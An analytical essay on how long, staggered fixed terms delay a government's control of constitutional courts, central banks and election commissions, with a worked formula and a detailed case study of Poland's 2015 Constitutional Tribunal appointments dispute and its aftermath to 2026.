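# How much time staggered and long fixed terms buy against the political capture of independent institutions

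## How a board changes hands one seat at a time

Many democracies leave some public decisions to small bodies that the government of the day does not command. Constitutional courts decide whether laws are compatible with the constitution, central bank boards set interest rates, and election commissions organise votes and handle complaints about them. Politicians still choose most of the members, so the law tries to stop any one government from choosing too many at once, usually by giving members long terms that end on different dates. A newly elected government then inherits other people's appointees and has to wait for seats to fall vacant.

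How many months a government must wait to gain control of a board depends on a few rules, simple arithmetic, and how often people leave early or break the rules. The same question would arise for people who jointly held the cryptographic keys to large AI computing clusters, since someone would have to choose their successors too.

A government has reasons to want these bodies on its side. A constitutional court can strike down its laws. The Venice Commission (2022), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, notes in a compilation of its opinions that this check matters more where a ruling coalition has a large majority and can fill practically all state institutions with people who share its views. A friendly court is also more useful to a government than no court, because it can declare a doubtful law valid and leave opponents with nowhere to take their complaint. A government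 may want control of the central bank so that it can have cheap credit before an election. Borrowing and hiring pick up quickly, and the inflation comes later, perhaps under a different government. An election commission's rulings may determine whether incumbents keep their jobs.

### What the four rules do

A fixed term is a period of office set by law that the appointing government cannot shorten at will. A stated number of years alone might inhibit a US president from removing someone but does not prevent it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026). A "for cause" rule gives stronger protection because it allows removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Of the 33 US executive boards and commissions that the service identified, 16 have such a rule in their founding statutes. In June 2026 the US Supreme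 Court struck down the rule for members of the Federal Trade Commission but upheld it for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

Long terms keep the body's turnover from following the electoral calendar. If judges served four years in a country with four-year parliaments, each new government could expect a new court. The Venice Commission recommends that judges' terms not coincide with parliamentary ones, so that no ruling party can have all the judges appointed to its liking.

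A member with a non-renewable term has no reason to please whoever would otherwise decide on reappointment, but good members have to leave when their terms end. A 1997 Venice Commission study accepted one reappointment after a long term so that excellent judges could stay on, though the Commission's later opinions tend to favour allowing none. American practice is looser, and Bednar (2018), in *Statutory Characteristics and Current Configurations of Independent Commissions*, found limits on reappointment in only six of the 24 US commissions examined. Some of those limits only bar members from succeeding themselves, and Bednar could not tell whether a president might later appoint a former member to a different seat.

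Staggered terms end on different dates, so seats fall vacant one or a few at a time. Without staggering, a long term only postpones the turnover. If fifteen judges all serve nine years from the same day, whoever governs when they leave picks the whole court. Seventeen of the 24 commissions Bednar covers stagger their terms. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* lists limiting any single president's influence as one purpose of the design.

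These rules still leave elected politicians some influence. In a 2020 opinion on Armenia, the Venice Commission welcomed twelve-year terms partly because regular, partial renewal lets a changing parliamentary majority elect judges who share its leanings and keeps the court in touch with society's views. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a US advocacy group, also sees it as an advantage of staggered terms that a president keeps some control through the appointments that come up. The rules delay political control by a length of time that can be calculated.

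### The arithmetic of the wait

The deciding number, $m$, is how many members must agree before the body can act. The blocking number is the fewest members who can stop it from acting, which equals the number of seats minus $m$, plus one. On a nine-seat court that decides by simple majority, both numbers are five.

Take a body with $N$ seats, terms of $T$ years and evenly spaced endings. One seat falls vacant every $T/N$ years. A government that starts with no members of its own waits for the first vacancy, which may come the day after it takes office or almost a full interval later. It then waits for $m - 1$ more. So it reaches the deciding number after a time $t$ of

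$$(m-1)\times\frac{T}{N} \;\le\; t \;\le\; m\times\frac{T}{N}$$

years. This is the time to majority: the months from a government's taking office until members it chose reach the deciding number. Because it is a plain count of months, it allows comparison between a court in Warsaw and a central bank in Brasília.

| Seats | Term | One vacancy every | Deciding number | Time to majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
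| 7 | 14 years | 2 years | 4 | 6 to 8 years (72 to 96 months) |
| 9 | 9 years | 1 year | 5 | 4 to 5 years (48 to 60 months) |
| 15 | 9 years | 0.6 years | 8 | 4.2 to 4.8 years (about 50 to 58 months) |

The top row uses the number of seats and term length of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, and the bottom row uses those of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal, although the Tribunal's terms do not end at even intervals.

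For both nine-year bodies, the middle of the range is four and a half years, because with an odd number of seats and a simple majority it is always exactly half the term. Going from nine seats to fifteen narrows the range but raises its lower end by only about two months. A designer who wants substantially more delay has to lengthen the terms or raise the deciding number.

Raising the number of votes needed to act lowers the number needed to block. If the nine-seat court needs six votes to act, the newcomer waits five to six years to decide cases, but needs only four seats to block them, which it gains in three to four years. Four judges who can stop every ruling may be enough for a government that mainly wants the court to leave its laws alone. An even number of seats has a similar effect. If a six-member body needs a majority of all its seats, three members can keep it from reaching the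 required four votes. The US Federal Election Commission has six voting members (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Staebler v. Carter*, 1979). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists supermajority voting among the options open to Congress, since it would force a president's appointees to win over a member from the other party. It also warns that an agency under such a rule might act slowly or not at all.

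The formula also requires that the government be an appointing majority, meaning a party or coalition that can fill vacant seats without anyone else's consent. Most governments are not appointing majorities where parliament elects judges by a two-thirds vote, but they can become one if the threshold drops after a deadlock. When Montenegro drafted a two-thirds rule in 2013, it considered a second round of voting that would require either a simple majority of all members of parliament or three fifths of them. The Venice Commission clearly preferred three fifths. With the lower threshold, the ruling parties could sit out the first round and then elect all five judges whom a parliamentary committee was to propose.

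### What breaks the calculation

The nine-seat court with nine-year terms, where appointing a majority takes four to five years, is a convenient baseline for showing how much that time can vary.

Suppose the terms are clustered, so that five of the nine end in the same year. A government that takes office just before that year gets a majority on the board within twelve months, while one that takes office just after it may wait almost nine years. Control of the board then depends on who governs in that year, and every party knows in advance which year it is.

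Milder clustering is common and often deliberate. Albania's constitution, as described in the Venice Commission's *Draft Opinion on the Appointment of Judges to the Constitutional Court* (2020), provides for nine judges with nine-year terms and replaces a third of them every three years. A single government that filled all three seats each time would need two rounds to appoint a majority of five, which would take three to six years. But the president, the Assembly and the High Court each appoint three of the nine, normally one per round. Leaving aside the council that ranks the candidates, a party that controlled the presidency and the necessary three fifths of the Assembly would gain two seats per round and need three rounds, or six to nine years. Splitting the power to appoint adds about three years here without lengthening anyone's term.

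If two members of the old majority resign in the new government's first weeks, the government needs only three scheduled vacancies to reach five seats, and the wait falls to between two and three years. This holds only if those two members would otherwise have stayed past the baseline date. If they were the next two due to leave, the government would get their seats sooner but would not reach five any earlier.

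Resignations are common enough that anyone designing a board should expect them. Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, describe a wave of resignations among the ordinary members of US regulatory commissions and suspect a link with the growing dominance of the chairs. In an extreme case, three of Albania's nine constitutional judges resigned between October 2016 and January 2018, and a constitutional vetting process for all judges removed five more by February 2019. The only judge left was Vitore Tusha, whose own term had expired in March 2017. A formula based on scheduled term endings would not have predicted these eight departures.

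A parliament can also remove all the sitting judges in a single vote, under the guise of reform, by introducing a fixed term where none existed and applying it to them immediately. The Venice Commission's opinion on Armenia approves of fixed terms in principle but holds that introducing them this way, without a transitional period, violates the rule that judges are irremovable.

**Members already friendly to the incoming government.** A party returning to power may find some of its old appointees still in their seats. A government with three sympathetic judges on the nine-seat court needs two more, so it waits one to two years. But if those three hold the next three seats to expire, its first three appointments only replace its own friends, and the wait goes back to four to five years. On a seven-seat board with fourteen-year terms, a party that starts with three friendly members whose terms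 don't expire next needs a single vacancy, so it waits between a day and two years, compared with six to eight years in the table.

A **holdover** is a member who stays in office after their term ends, until a successor takes the seat. The Venice Commission has repeatedly recommended allowing holdovers, in one country after another, because appointing bodies often act late, sometimes on purpose. It mentions a European court that had too few judges for a quorum for more than a year and a half, and so could not sit. Human Rights Action's *Venice Commission* (2026) reports that Montenegro received the same advice more recently. Twenty of Bednar's 24 American commissions allow holdovers, and nine of those twenty limit how long they may last.

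Holdovers can shorten or lengthen a government's wait for a majority. If an earlier deadlock has left two holdovers on the nine-seat court, an incoming government with an appointing majority can replace both in its first week. It then needs only three scheduled vacancies, which takes two to three years. If the government needs the consent of a hostile second chamber, that chamber can keep an old member in place by refusing every successor. Banning holdovers doesn't solve the problem, because empty seats also affect who has a majority. With two of nine seats empty and a law that requires only a majority of those present, four votes decide. In a 2016 opinion on Ukraine, the Commission worried about the tactic of delaying appointments to influence the majority inside the court.

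When a board member leaves early and the replacement gets a full new term, the seat's end date shifts, and several terms can end up expiring together. A remainder rule prevents this by having the replacement serve only the rest of the original term. For example, a five-seat commission might have five-year terms, with one ending each year. In year one, the first seat expires on schedule and its new term runs to year six. That same year, the members whose terms end in years four and five resign. If their replacements get full terms, those also run to year six, so three of the five terms now end together. A government that takes office just before then can appoint a majority within a year, instead of the two to three years it would need under the even schedule. Under a remainder rule, the two replacements' terms would still end in years four and five.

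The remainder rule also removes a reason for tactical resignation. Where replacements get full terms, a member loyal to an outgoing government can resign a month before an election so that the government can appoint someone for the next nine years. Under the remainder rule, the successor serves only the time the member had left. Perhaps this is why the rule is so common. Of Bednar's 24 commissions, 22 have it.

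A related safeguard ties terms to the calendar. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why President Obama Likely Will Nominate a Republican for Two Terms* explains that at the US Securities and Exchange Commission one of five terms ends every 5 June, regardless of when the Senate confirms the successor. A late confirmation therefore shortens the successor's time in office without changing the schedule. The same piece describes how a president can extend an appointee's service by nominating one person for both the last months of an expiring term and the full term that follows. Where terms are meant to be non-renewable, the law has to specify whether serving the remainder of a term counts as the one term allowed.

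Once a schedule has drifted, someone has to serve a short term to repair it. When Albania amended its constitution in 2016, two of the court's nine terms were due to end in 2017 and 2020, out of step with their groups. The amendment gave the next judges in those two seats eight years instead of nine, so that three terms would end in each of 2025, 2028 and 2031. The resignations and removals then emptied the court, but the remainder rule kept the planned end dates in force for the replacements.

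### A majority of appointees is not yet capture

Capture means that a body's decisions follow the wishes of the government it should be independent of. A majority of appointees makes capture possible but does not prove it. Judges and governors with secure, non-renewable terms can decide against the wishes of the people who chose them, and the rules exist partly to protect them when they do. Members can also start following the government's wishes long before its appointees hold a majority. The Congressional Research Service notes that an appointee may follow the president's preferences for political or policy reasons regardless of the removal rules.

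A chair can also block a board's majority. In December 2021 the Democratic members of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, outnumbered the Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams, by three to one. They tried to issue a request for information, a modest step, and she blocked it. Phillips, in *Commission Chairs*, attributes this to the agency's staff reporting to the chair. Where the chair has that kind of power, when a government can name the chair may matter more than when it gains a majority on the board.

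Devins (2026), in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, doubts that statutory design matters most and gives more weight to politics between the president and Congress. If Devins is right, a schedule of terms holds only as long as politicians expect breaking it to hurt them. This is a serious objection to using the formula as a forecast, but a weaker one to using it as a benchmark, because the difference between the months a government should have needed under the schedule and the months it actually needed shows how much delay was lost to politics.

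## Poland in 2015: the fight over five Constitutional Tribunal seats

The Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, elects the 15 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal individually by an absolute majority, each for a single nine-year term. Any party or coalition that controls the Sejm can therefore choose new judges, limited only by how many seats fall vacant while it holds its majority.

Polish law did not require the judges' terms to end at even intervals. The Sejm had elected five judges in late 2006, so in 2015 five terms ended within 32 days: three on 6 November, one on 2 December and one on 8 December. The parliamentary election was on 25 October, and the new Sejm first sat on 12 November. Three seats therefore fell vacant in the last week of the old Sejm, whose majority had just lost the election, and two in the first month of the new one.

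Civic Platform, a liberal party in government since 2007, led the outgoing majority in the Sejm. Law and Justice, the conservative opposition, won the new majority with 235 of the 460 seats. To control the Tribunal, it needed to fill eight seats. If it filled all five of the disputed seats, it would still need three more vacancies. If the old Sejm filled three and the new one two, it would need six, and if Civic Platform filled all five, it would need eight.

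### Article 137

The dispute grew out of a bill that President Bronisław Komorowski sent to the Sejm in July 2013. A team headed by the Tribunal's president had worked out the reasoning for it. The bill would have let courts, law faculties and the legal professions propose candidates for the Tribunal, according to *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015* (Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed, 2016), a chronicle published by the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw. Deputies removed that provision in committee. The original bill had no special rule for the seats falling vacant in 2015.

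On 12 May 2015, after almost two years of work on the bill, the Civic Platform deputy Robert Kropiwnicki proposed a transitional provision that became Article 137 of the Constitutional Tribunal Act of 25 June 2015. The Act ordinarily required nominations to reach the speaker of the Sejm at least three months before a judge's term ended. For judges whose terms ended in 2015, Article 137 instead set a deadline of 30 days from the Act's entry into force. This allowed the old Sejm to nominate and elect successors to all five.

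Kropiwnicki argued that a new parliament first has to choose its own officers and form a government. He thought it would not elect judges before February or March, which might leave the Tribunal short of judges for about six months. The new Sejm actually elected five judges 20 days after it first met, although it was in an unusual hurry. He had a point about the three November seats. The ordinary deadline for them was 6 August, three months before 6 November, but the Act entered into force only on 30 August, so nobody could have met it. Those seats needed a transitional rule, but it didn't have to cover the December seats.

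The proposal looked worse because it came two days after the first round of the presidential election, in which Komorowski finished about one percentage point behind Andrzej Duda, the Law and Justice candidate. *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, Kida and Romanowski's openly partisan defence of Law and Justice's position, describes the provision as the liberals' response to losing the presidency. That chronology is slightly off, since Komorowski did not lose the run-off until 24 May, twelve days after Kropiwnicki spoke. But the Sejm passed the Act after the run-off, when the majority had good reason to expect a second defeat in the autumn.

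On 7 June the Helsinki Foundation warned the Senate, the upper house, that the provision was unacceptable because it let the sitting Sejm fill two seats that would fall vacant during the next Sejm's term. The Senate left the provision unchanged, and Komorowski signed the Act on 21 July.

### Two elections for the same seats

Nominations closed on 29 September. A coalition of non-governmental organisations that had monitored elections to the Tribunal since 2006 complained that this left only days to examine candidates for a third of the court. It invited the candidates to a public debate, but none came. On 8 October, at its last session and 17 days before the parliamentary election, the Sejm elected all five judges.

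These were midnight appointments, which an outgoing majority makes shortly before it loses power. Critics object that politicians who expect to lose an election can still choose officials who will serve long after it, in this case for nine years. Defenders respond that a parliament keeps its powers until its term ends, and that leaving a seat empty for the other side is also a political choice.

A judge of the Tribunal takes up the post by swearing an oath before the President of Poland. Duda, President since 6 August, did not swear in any of the five, so they could not start work. In a radio interview on 11 November he called their election in October "a gross violation of democratic principles" and said the old majority had forced it through at the last minute.

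On 23 October, Law and Justice deputies asked the Tribunal to review the Act, including Article 137, and the Tribunal planned to hear the challenge to Article 137 on 25 November. The deputies withdrew the application on 10 November, two weeks after their party won the election. A week later, deputies from Civic Platform, the party that had passed Article 137, filed largely the same application. Presumably they hoped that a ruling would save at least some of the five judges' seats.

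The new majority moved faster than the Tribunal. Its deputies submitted an amending bill on 13 November. The Sejm passed it on 19 November, and the Senate approved it and Duda signed it the next day. The new law repealed Article 137, opened a new seven-day window for nominating candidates to the same five seats, and cut short the terms of the Tribunal's president and vice-president. It took effect on 5 December, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021).

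On 25 November the Sejm adopted five resolutions declaring that the October elections of judges had no legal effect, and asked Duda not to receive the oaths. The drafters accepted that the Sejm cannot dismiss a lawfully elected judge, but argued that it was dismissing nobody, because a defective election had produced no judges. The Sejm then changed its rules of procedure, which had required candidates to be nominated at least 30 days before a departing judge's term ended. The change let the speaker set another deadline where circumstances required an election, and he chose 1 December.

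On 30 November the Tribunal called on the Sejm not to elect any judges until it had ruled. The Act gave the Tribunal no express power to issue such an order in a case brought by deputies, so it relied on the code of civil procedure. The Sejm ignored the order and elected five judges on 2 December, three days before the new law entered into force. Szuleka and colleagues conclude that these elections had no legal basis. Law and Justice's defenders reply that the constitution itself gives the Sejm the power to elect judges.

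Duda swore in four of the new judges that night, at a ceremony to which the media were not invited. In the morning the four went to the Tribunal, where its president, Andrzej Rzepliński, refused to let them sit until it was clear whether their elections were valid. The Tribunal began its hearing on Article 137 at nine o'clock the same day (Constitutional Tribunal, 2015).

| Term ended | Sejm in office on that day | Elected on 8 October | Elected on 2 December | Election with a valid basis under the Tribunal's rulings |
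|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November (three seats) | Old | Roman Hauser, Andrzej Jakubecki, Krzysztof Ślebzak | Henryk Cioch, Lech Morawski, Mariusz Muszyński | October |
| 2 December | New | Bronisław Sitek | Piotr Pszczółkowski | December |
| 8 December | New | Andrzej Sokala | Julia Przyłębska | December |

### Which Sejm fills a seat

The Constitutional Tribunal (2015) delivered judgment K 34/15 later on 3 December, with a bench of five. It first had to show that Article 137 was still open to review, since the 30 days for nominations had long passed. It reasoned that filling a seat is one process, which begins with a nomination and ends with the oath. None of the five judges elected in October had sworn the oath, so the process was unfinished and Article 137 was still in use as one of its legal grounds.

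The constitution provides for 15 judges "chosen individually by the Sejm", without specifying which Sejm. The Tribunal held that each seat must be filled by the Sejm whose term covers the day the departing judge's term ends. It reasoned that long, individually timed terms are meant to let the court include judges chosen by two or even three successive Sejms. A Sejm that fills seats ahead of time takes a later Sejm's share of the appointments. The Tribunal added that if a Sejm may fill a seat that falls vacant a month after its own term ends, it is hard to see why it may not fill seats that fall vacant years later.

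The rule has an exception for a Sejm that cannot fill a seat in time because no candidate has enough support or an election is too close. The duty then passes to the next Sejm. A temporary vacancy is acceptable when it arises this way, but not when someone creates it as a strategy.

In 2015, this meant that the old Sejm, whose term ran until 11 November, could elect successors to the three judges who left on 6 November. The other two seats belonged to the new Sejm. The Tribunal checked whether this depended on the election date, which was still unknown when parliament passed Article 137. Even with an election on 1 November, the latest possible day, the old Sejm's term would have ended by 30 November, two days before the fourth seat fell vacant. It was therefore already foreseeable in June that the December seats would belong to the next Sejm.

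The Tribunal also rejected the argument that the transitional rule was necessary. It noted that the bill had been before the Sejm since July 2013 and that parliament could have written a narrower rule or applied the new procedure only from later elections.

The case of the three November seats is less clear-cut than the judgment suggests. The President chooses the day on which a new Sejm first sits, within 30 days of the election, and had not yet done so when the old Sejm voted on 8 October. Critics of the judgment therefore argue that the old Sejm did not know whether those seats would fall vacant during its own term. That term had begun on 8 November 2011. If a Sejm is entitled to its full four years, the old one was certain to last until 7 November 2015, one day after the three judges left, so the Tribunal's rule still gives a clear answer.

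It is also hard to reconcile with the same Act's deadline for nominations, which is three months before a term ends. If a seat falls vacant in a new Sejm's first three months, the deadline passes before that Sejm exists. The Tribunal upheld the deadline but examined it only against other parts of the constitution.

The Tribunal also held that a person becomes a judge when the Sejm completes the election, and that the oath only allows the judge to begin work. The President must therefore receive the oath without delay. If he could choose whom to swear in, he would in effect help select the judges, a task the constitution gives to the Sejm alone. The Tribunal allowed a short delay in a few extreme cases, such as the discovery that the Sejm had never adopted a resolution electing the person. Doubts about the law under which the Sejm had held the election did not justify a delay, because only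 the Tribunal could settle them. The Tribunal warned that a president who withheld oaths could prevent the full bench from assembling to decide whether he was unable to perform his duties.

The Tribunal could review Article 137 only because Duda had not sworn in the five judges. It said that an earlier judgment, on a 2003 appointment to the Monetary Policy Council, had different effects because that appointment was already complete. If Duda had sworn in all five in October, as the Tribunal's reading of his duty suggests he should have, the two early elections might well have stood. Waiting for the Tribunal to rule therefore had some justification, but Duda swore in the rival judges a few hours before the ruling.

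### The complaint about the Sejm's own rules

Law and Justice also argued that the October elections of judges had broken the Sejm's rules of procedure. The constitution reserves the Sejm's internal organisation and the conduct of its work for those rules, which already set a deadline for nominating judges. On this view, parliament could not set a different deadline by statute, and elections held under that deadline were defective from the start.

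The Constitutional Tribunal accepted that the constitution protects the Sejm's control over its own affairs, but denied that electing constitutional judges is a purely internal matter. Late elections can leave the court unable to work, which affects other state institutions. Parliament may therefore regulate the deadline by statute, and any rules of procedure on the same subject must be consistent with that statute.

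The complaint is also weak on its facts. The old rule required nominations at least 30 days before a term ended. The October nominations closed on 29 September, 38 days before the first three terms ended. If the old deadline was a minimum, the October candidates met both the old deadline and the new one. The December candidates, nominated on 1 December for seats that had become vacant on 6 November, would have missed the old deadline by weeks, and the Sejm had to change the rule before it could elect them.

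A month later, the Tribunal considered a request from Civic Platform deputies to strike down the resolutions of both November and December. In *The Sejm's resolutions on the invalidity of the Sejm's resolutions* (2016), it declined to rule on them because it can review only acts that contain general legal rules, and the election of a particular person is not such an act. It nevertheless observed that an election is void from the beginning only if it has an obvious and glaring defect, and that no Polish law authorises the Sejm or anyone else to declare one void. The Tribunal had examined the documents of the October elections and found no breach. It also noted that the explanations attached to the November resolutions mentioned irregularities without specifying any.

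Law and Justice benefited from similar reasoning. In judgment K 35/15 of 9 December, on the amending law of November, the Constitutional Tribunal (2015) recognised that the new majority had repeatedly broken the Sejm's rules in passing the law. It struck down several provisions but let the law as a whole stand, repeating its 2013 view that a breach of those rules does not by itself violate the constitution. The Tribunal could hardly have departed from that view, because doing so required a full bench of at least nine judges, and only ten were active, two of whom had asked to stand aside.

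### Two seats against five

Law and Justice's supporters have a good case that Civic Platform started the fight. Civic Platform inserted a provision that nobody had asked for in two years of drafting, when it could already see that it might lose power. The provision covered two seats that belonged to the next Sejm under every possible election timetable, and the party ignored a specific warning about them. Kida and Romanowski argue that the aim was a court of fifteen judges aligned with one camp, which could block the programme of a newly elected government. The Tribunal's judgment confirms that the early election of two judges was unconstitutional. If the old Sejm had filled only the three November seats, the new majority would have lacked its best argument for intervening.

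They also had reasons to distrust the Tribunal. Its president had led the team that prepared the original bill, and two of its judges had attended the subcommittee that worked on it. In the Sejm debate of 25 November, the Law and Justice deputy Stanisław Piotrowicz said that this made the Tribunal a judge in its own case. The Tribunal answered that it was reviewing general rules about an institution, in which no judge had a personal interest, and that somebody has to review such rules. Neither of the judges who had attended the subcommittee sat on the bench that decided K 34/15. The disputed provision came from a deputy in committee, not from the Tribunal.

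The case against Law and Justice is that it answered a wrong over two seats by taking five. A lawful remedy was already under way. The party's own application was due for a hearing on 25 November and, judging by K 34/15, would have won back the two December seats. Law and Justice withdrew the application, and on the day set for the hearing the Sejm passed resolutions claiming all five seats. The party then disregarded the Tribunal's request to wait, and Duda swore in four judges overnight, so there were already rival judges for the seats when the ruling came. The two parties took similar numbers of seats without a right to them, two for Civic Platform and three for Law and Justice. But the Tribunal had stopped Civic Platform's attempt, and nobody chosen for its two extra seats was ever sworn in.

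Kida and Romanowski offer two legal defences for the three additional judges. One is the principle of discontinuity, under which a parliament's unfinished business lapses when its term ends. The October judges had not taken their oaths, so in their view the process was unfinished and the new Sejm could begin it again. The Tribunal held that the Sejm's part had finished with the vote, and in its January decision it rejected the argument from discontinuity outright. The argument also has a practical problem. The process was unfinished because Duda had not acted, so if discontinuity applied, any president could give his own party a second chance at a seat by delaying an oath until after the next election.

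Their other defence deserves more weight. They argue that the Tribunal had reviewed a provision about nomination deadlines and had no power to decide which individuals were judges. They also argue that its judgments take effect only when published, and that the new judges had sworn their oaths by then. The first argument is largely right, since the Tribunal conceded in January that it could not review the elections themselves. Its comments on the validity of the three October elections were in the reasons for its judgment, and Polish lawyers disagree about how far reasons bind other institutions. The second argument is less persuasive, because the government controlled the publication date. On 10 December Beata Kempa, the head of the prime minister's office, told the Tribunal that she was withholding publication because five judges had decided a case that required the full bench. The judgment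 appeared in the official journal on 16 December.

In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found grave irregularities in the election of one of the three additional judges, who had taken a seat the old Sejm had already filled.

### What the law had left open

If the Tribunal's fifteen terms had been evenly staggered, one seat would have fallen vacant about every seven months, and at most one in the weeks around the 2015 election. An outgoing majority that filled that seat early would have gained only one judge in fifteen, and its successor would have had less reason to overturn the appointment. Instead, five terms ended close together, so a third of the court was at stake when both sides had most to gain from bending the rules. Civic Platform did not create this cluster, which dated from 2006, and Polish law offered no way to spread the seats out again.

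Until 3 December, the rule on which Sejm fills a seat could only be inferred from the constitution's text, and by then two Sejms had voted. A clear rule in the Act might have prevented the early elections of judges, or at least made them harder to defend, but it would not have resolved the dispute over the oath.

Parliament had required judges to swear the oath before the President, but it had set no deadline, named no other official who could receive the oath if he declined, and fixed no date after which a judge could start work without it. The Civic Platform deputies who brought the case wanted judges to swear before the Sejm or its speaker, on the principle that the institution that elects an official should also receive the oath. The Constitutional Tribunal rejected this proposal. It kept the President's role and ruled that receiving the oath was his duty, but it had no means of enforcing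 that duty. The President's office replied that he could not receive the oaths of the October judges because he had already sworn in five others. If the Tribunal had struck down the requirement, the three might have taken their seats without him, although Rzepliński would then have had to defy both the President and the government.

Law and Justice's November law gave an elected judge 30 days to swear the oath and made the nine-year term begin with the oath. In K 35/15 the Constitutional Tribunal struck down both changes. It thought 30 days was too long for a duty the President had to perform at once, and that starting the term with the oath would give him influence over when it began. The ruling is consistent in principle with K 34/15, but it meant that a judge lost time in office if the President refused to accept the oath. By established practice, a term runs from the election, or from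 the vacancy if that comes later. On the Tribunal's view, the terms of Hauser, Jakubecki and Ślebzak had therefore been running since 7 November, whether or not they could sit.

The stalemate soon helped the government in another way. On 22 December the Sejm passed a second amending law, which took effect on 28 December. The law required a full bench of at least 13 judges for most cases, up from nine, and a two-thirds majority for any full-bench decision. The Tribunal also had to hear cases in the order they arrived, so it could not hear a challenge to the new law first.

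The new quorum of thirteen mattered more than the two-thirds rule. Ten judges remained from before the dispute, and in January Rzepliński admitted two more, Pszczółkowski and Przyłębska, whose seats belonged to the new Sejm. To reach thirteen, either Duda had to swear in at least one of the three disputed judges from October, or Rzepliński had to admit at least one of the three disputed judges from December. Until one of them gave way, the Tribunal could not assemble the required bench, even though Law and Justice had chosen only five judges, well short of the eight needed for a majority.

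## Poland from 2016 to 2026: counting what the terms bought

Law and Justice still lacked three seats, and how long it would have to wait for them depended on when the other ten terms on the Tribunal ended. The table lists every term in progress at the start of November 2015. Its running totals assume that the Sejm fills each seat as soon as it becomes vacant.

| Term due to end | Judges leaving | Law and Justice's total if the three valid October judges serve | Its total if the new Sejm fills all five 2015 seats |
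|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2015 | Maria Gintowt-Jankowicz, Wojciech Hermeliński, Marek Kotlinowski | 0 | 3 |
| 2 December 2015 | Zbigniew Cieślak | 1 | 4 |
| 8 December 2015 | Teresa Liszcz | 2 | 5 |
| April 2016 | Mirosław Granat | 3 | 6 |
| December 2016 | Andrzej Rzepliński | 4 | 7 |
| June 2017 | Stanisław Biernat | 5 | **8** |
| May 2019 | Sławomira Wronkowska-Jaśkiewicz | 6 | 9 |
| December 2019 | Stanisław Rymar, Piotr Tuleja, Marek Zubik | **9** | 12 |
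| January 2020 | Małgorzata Pyziak-Szafnicka | 10 | 13 |
| May 2020 | Andrzej Wróbel | 11 | 14 |
| July 2021 | Leon Kieres | 12 | 15 |

Beata Szydło's Law and Justice government took office on 16 November 2015. If President Duda had sworn in the three judges validly elected that October, Law and Justice would have held six seats on the Tribunal by May 2019. It would have passed the eight needed for a majority only in December 2019, after about 49 months in office, when three terms ended together. Evenly staggered terms on a court of this size would have delayed a majority by 50 to 58 months, so the Tribunal's uneven terms would have delayed it almost as long.

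Poland also held an election in October 2019, and the new Sejm first sat in November. Under the rule in K 34/15, the Sejm in office when a seat falls vacant fills that seat, so the Sejm elected in 2015 could not have appointed a majority of the Tribunal. Law and Justice would have needed a second election win, which it got in 2019, so the terms would only have delayed its majority.

By filling all five seats, the governing party gained its eighth seat in June 2017, about 19 months after taking office. Without the three disputed seats, it would have waited roughly two and a half years longer, because only one term ended between June 2017 and December 2019.

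Civic Platform stood to gain much less from its two extra seats, and electing those two judges early badly damaged its case. If all five October judges had served, Law and Justice would have needed eight later vacancies for a majority. The eighth came in January 2020, so the extra judges would have delayed that majority by only about a month compared with the lawful count. Two more unsympathetic judges would also have made governing harder in the meantime and protected the government's opponents if other judges resigned.

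Only one judge, Wróbel, left early, returning to the Supreme Court in January 2017, more than three years before his term was due to end. In February the Sejm elected Grzegorz Jędrejek in his place. Jędrejek, elected 15 months after Law and Justice took office, was the eighth judge the party had chosen. Its judges had by then been running the Tribunal for two months.

### Why the presidency counted for more than one vote

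Rzepliński's term as a judge ended on 19 December 2016, and his presidency of the Tribunal ended with it. The Tribunal then had eight judges from before the dispute and seven chosen by Law and Justice. The seven included Rzepliński's successor, Michał Warciński, and the three disputed judges whom Rzepliński had kept from hearing cases.

A new statute let Duda name an acting president of the Tribunal, and he chose Julia Przyłębska. On 20 December she admitted the three disputed judges and convened the whole court to propose candidates for the permanent post. Only six judges voted, including the three she had just admitted. Duda appointed her the next day. Opponents contested her leadership on procedural grounds for the next eight years (Szczerbiak 2026, *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*). Law and Justice thus had working control after 13 months in government,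 with seven of the fifteen seats.

The president of the Tribunal assigns judges to cases, and most cases go to panels of three or five. On the morning of 20 December, Law and Justice had chosen four of the twelve judges able to sit. If the court had drawn five-judge panels at random, those four would have formed a majority on about 15% of them. Admitting the three disputed judges raised that to about 43%. A president who can choose the panel can guarantee a majority with only three reliable judges. The statute required alphabetical order, but it also required the president to take account of the type and number of cases, which left some room for choice.

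Przyłębska could also affect which judges were available to hear cases. Early in 2017 she sent the vice-president, Biernat, on leave, and he did not return before his term ended in June. Rymar, Tuleja and Zubik stopped receiving cases after the justice minister challenged their 2010 election. Wróbel had gone too, so only three of the eight longer-serving judges were still hearing cases, alongside seven chosen by Law and Justice. Only Wróbel's term had ended early, and he had left by choice.

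These figures rest on the assumption that judges vote with the party that chose them, but the judges elected by Law and Justice majorities later disagreed among themselves. In 2023 six of them argued that Przyłębska's term as president had run out, and for months the Tribunal could not assemble a full bench. Her power over panels did not help in cases that required nearly all the judges to attend.

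### Fifteen judges left behind

Law and Justice lost its majority in the election of October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk, the leader of Civic Platform, took office on 13 December. By then Law and Justice majorities had elected all fifteen judges, and the nine-year terms that should have slowed the party down in 2015 now protected its appointees. Even if the party had respected the judicial elections of October 2015, its appointees would have held twelve of the fifteen seats, because a party that governs for eight years will replace nearly everyone on a court with nine-year terms.

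| Seat vacant from | Judges leaving | Seats the coalition could have filled |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Mariusz Muszyński, Piotr Pszczółkowski, Julia Przyłębska | 3 |
| April 2025 | Zbigniew Jędrzejewski | 4 |
| December 2025 | Michał Warciński, Krystyna Pawłowicz | 6 |
| June 2026 | Andrzej Zielonacki | 7 |
| September 2026 | Justyn Piskorski | **8** |
| January 2027 | Jarosław Wyrembak | 9 |

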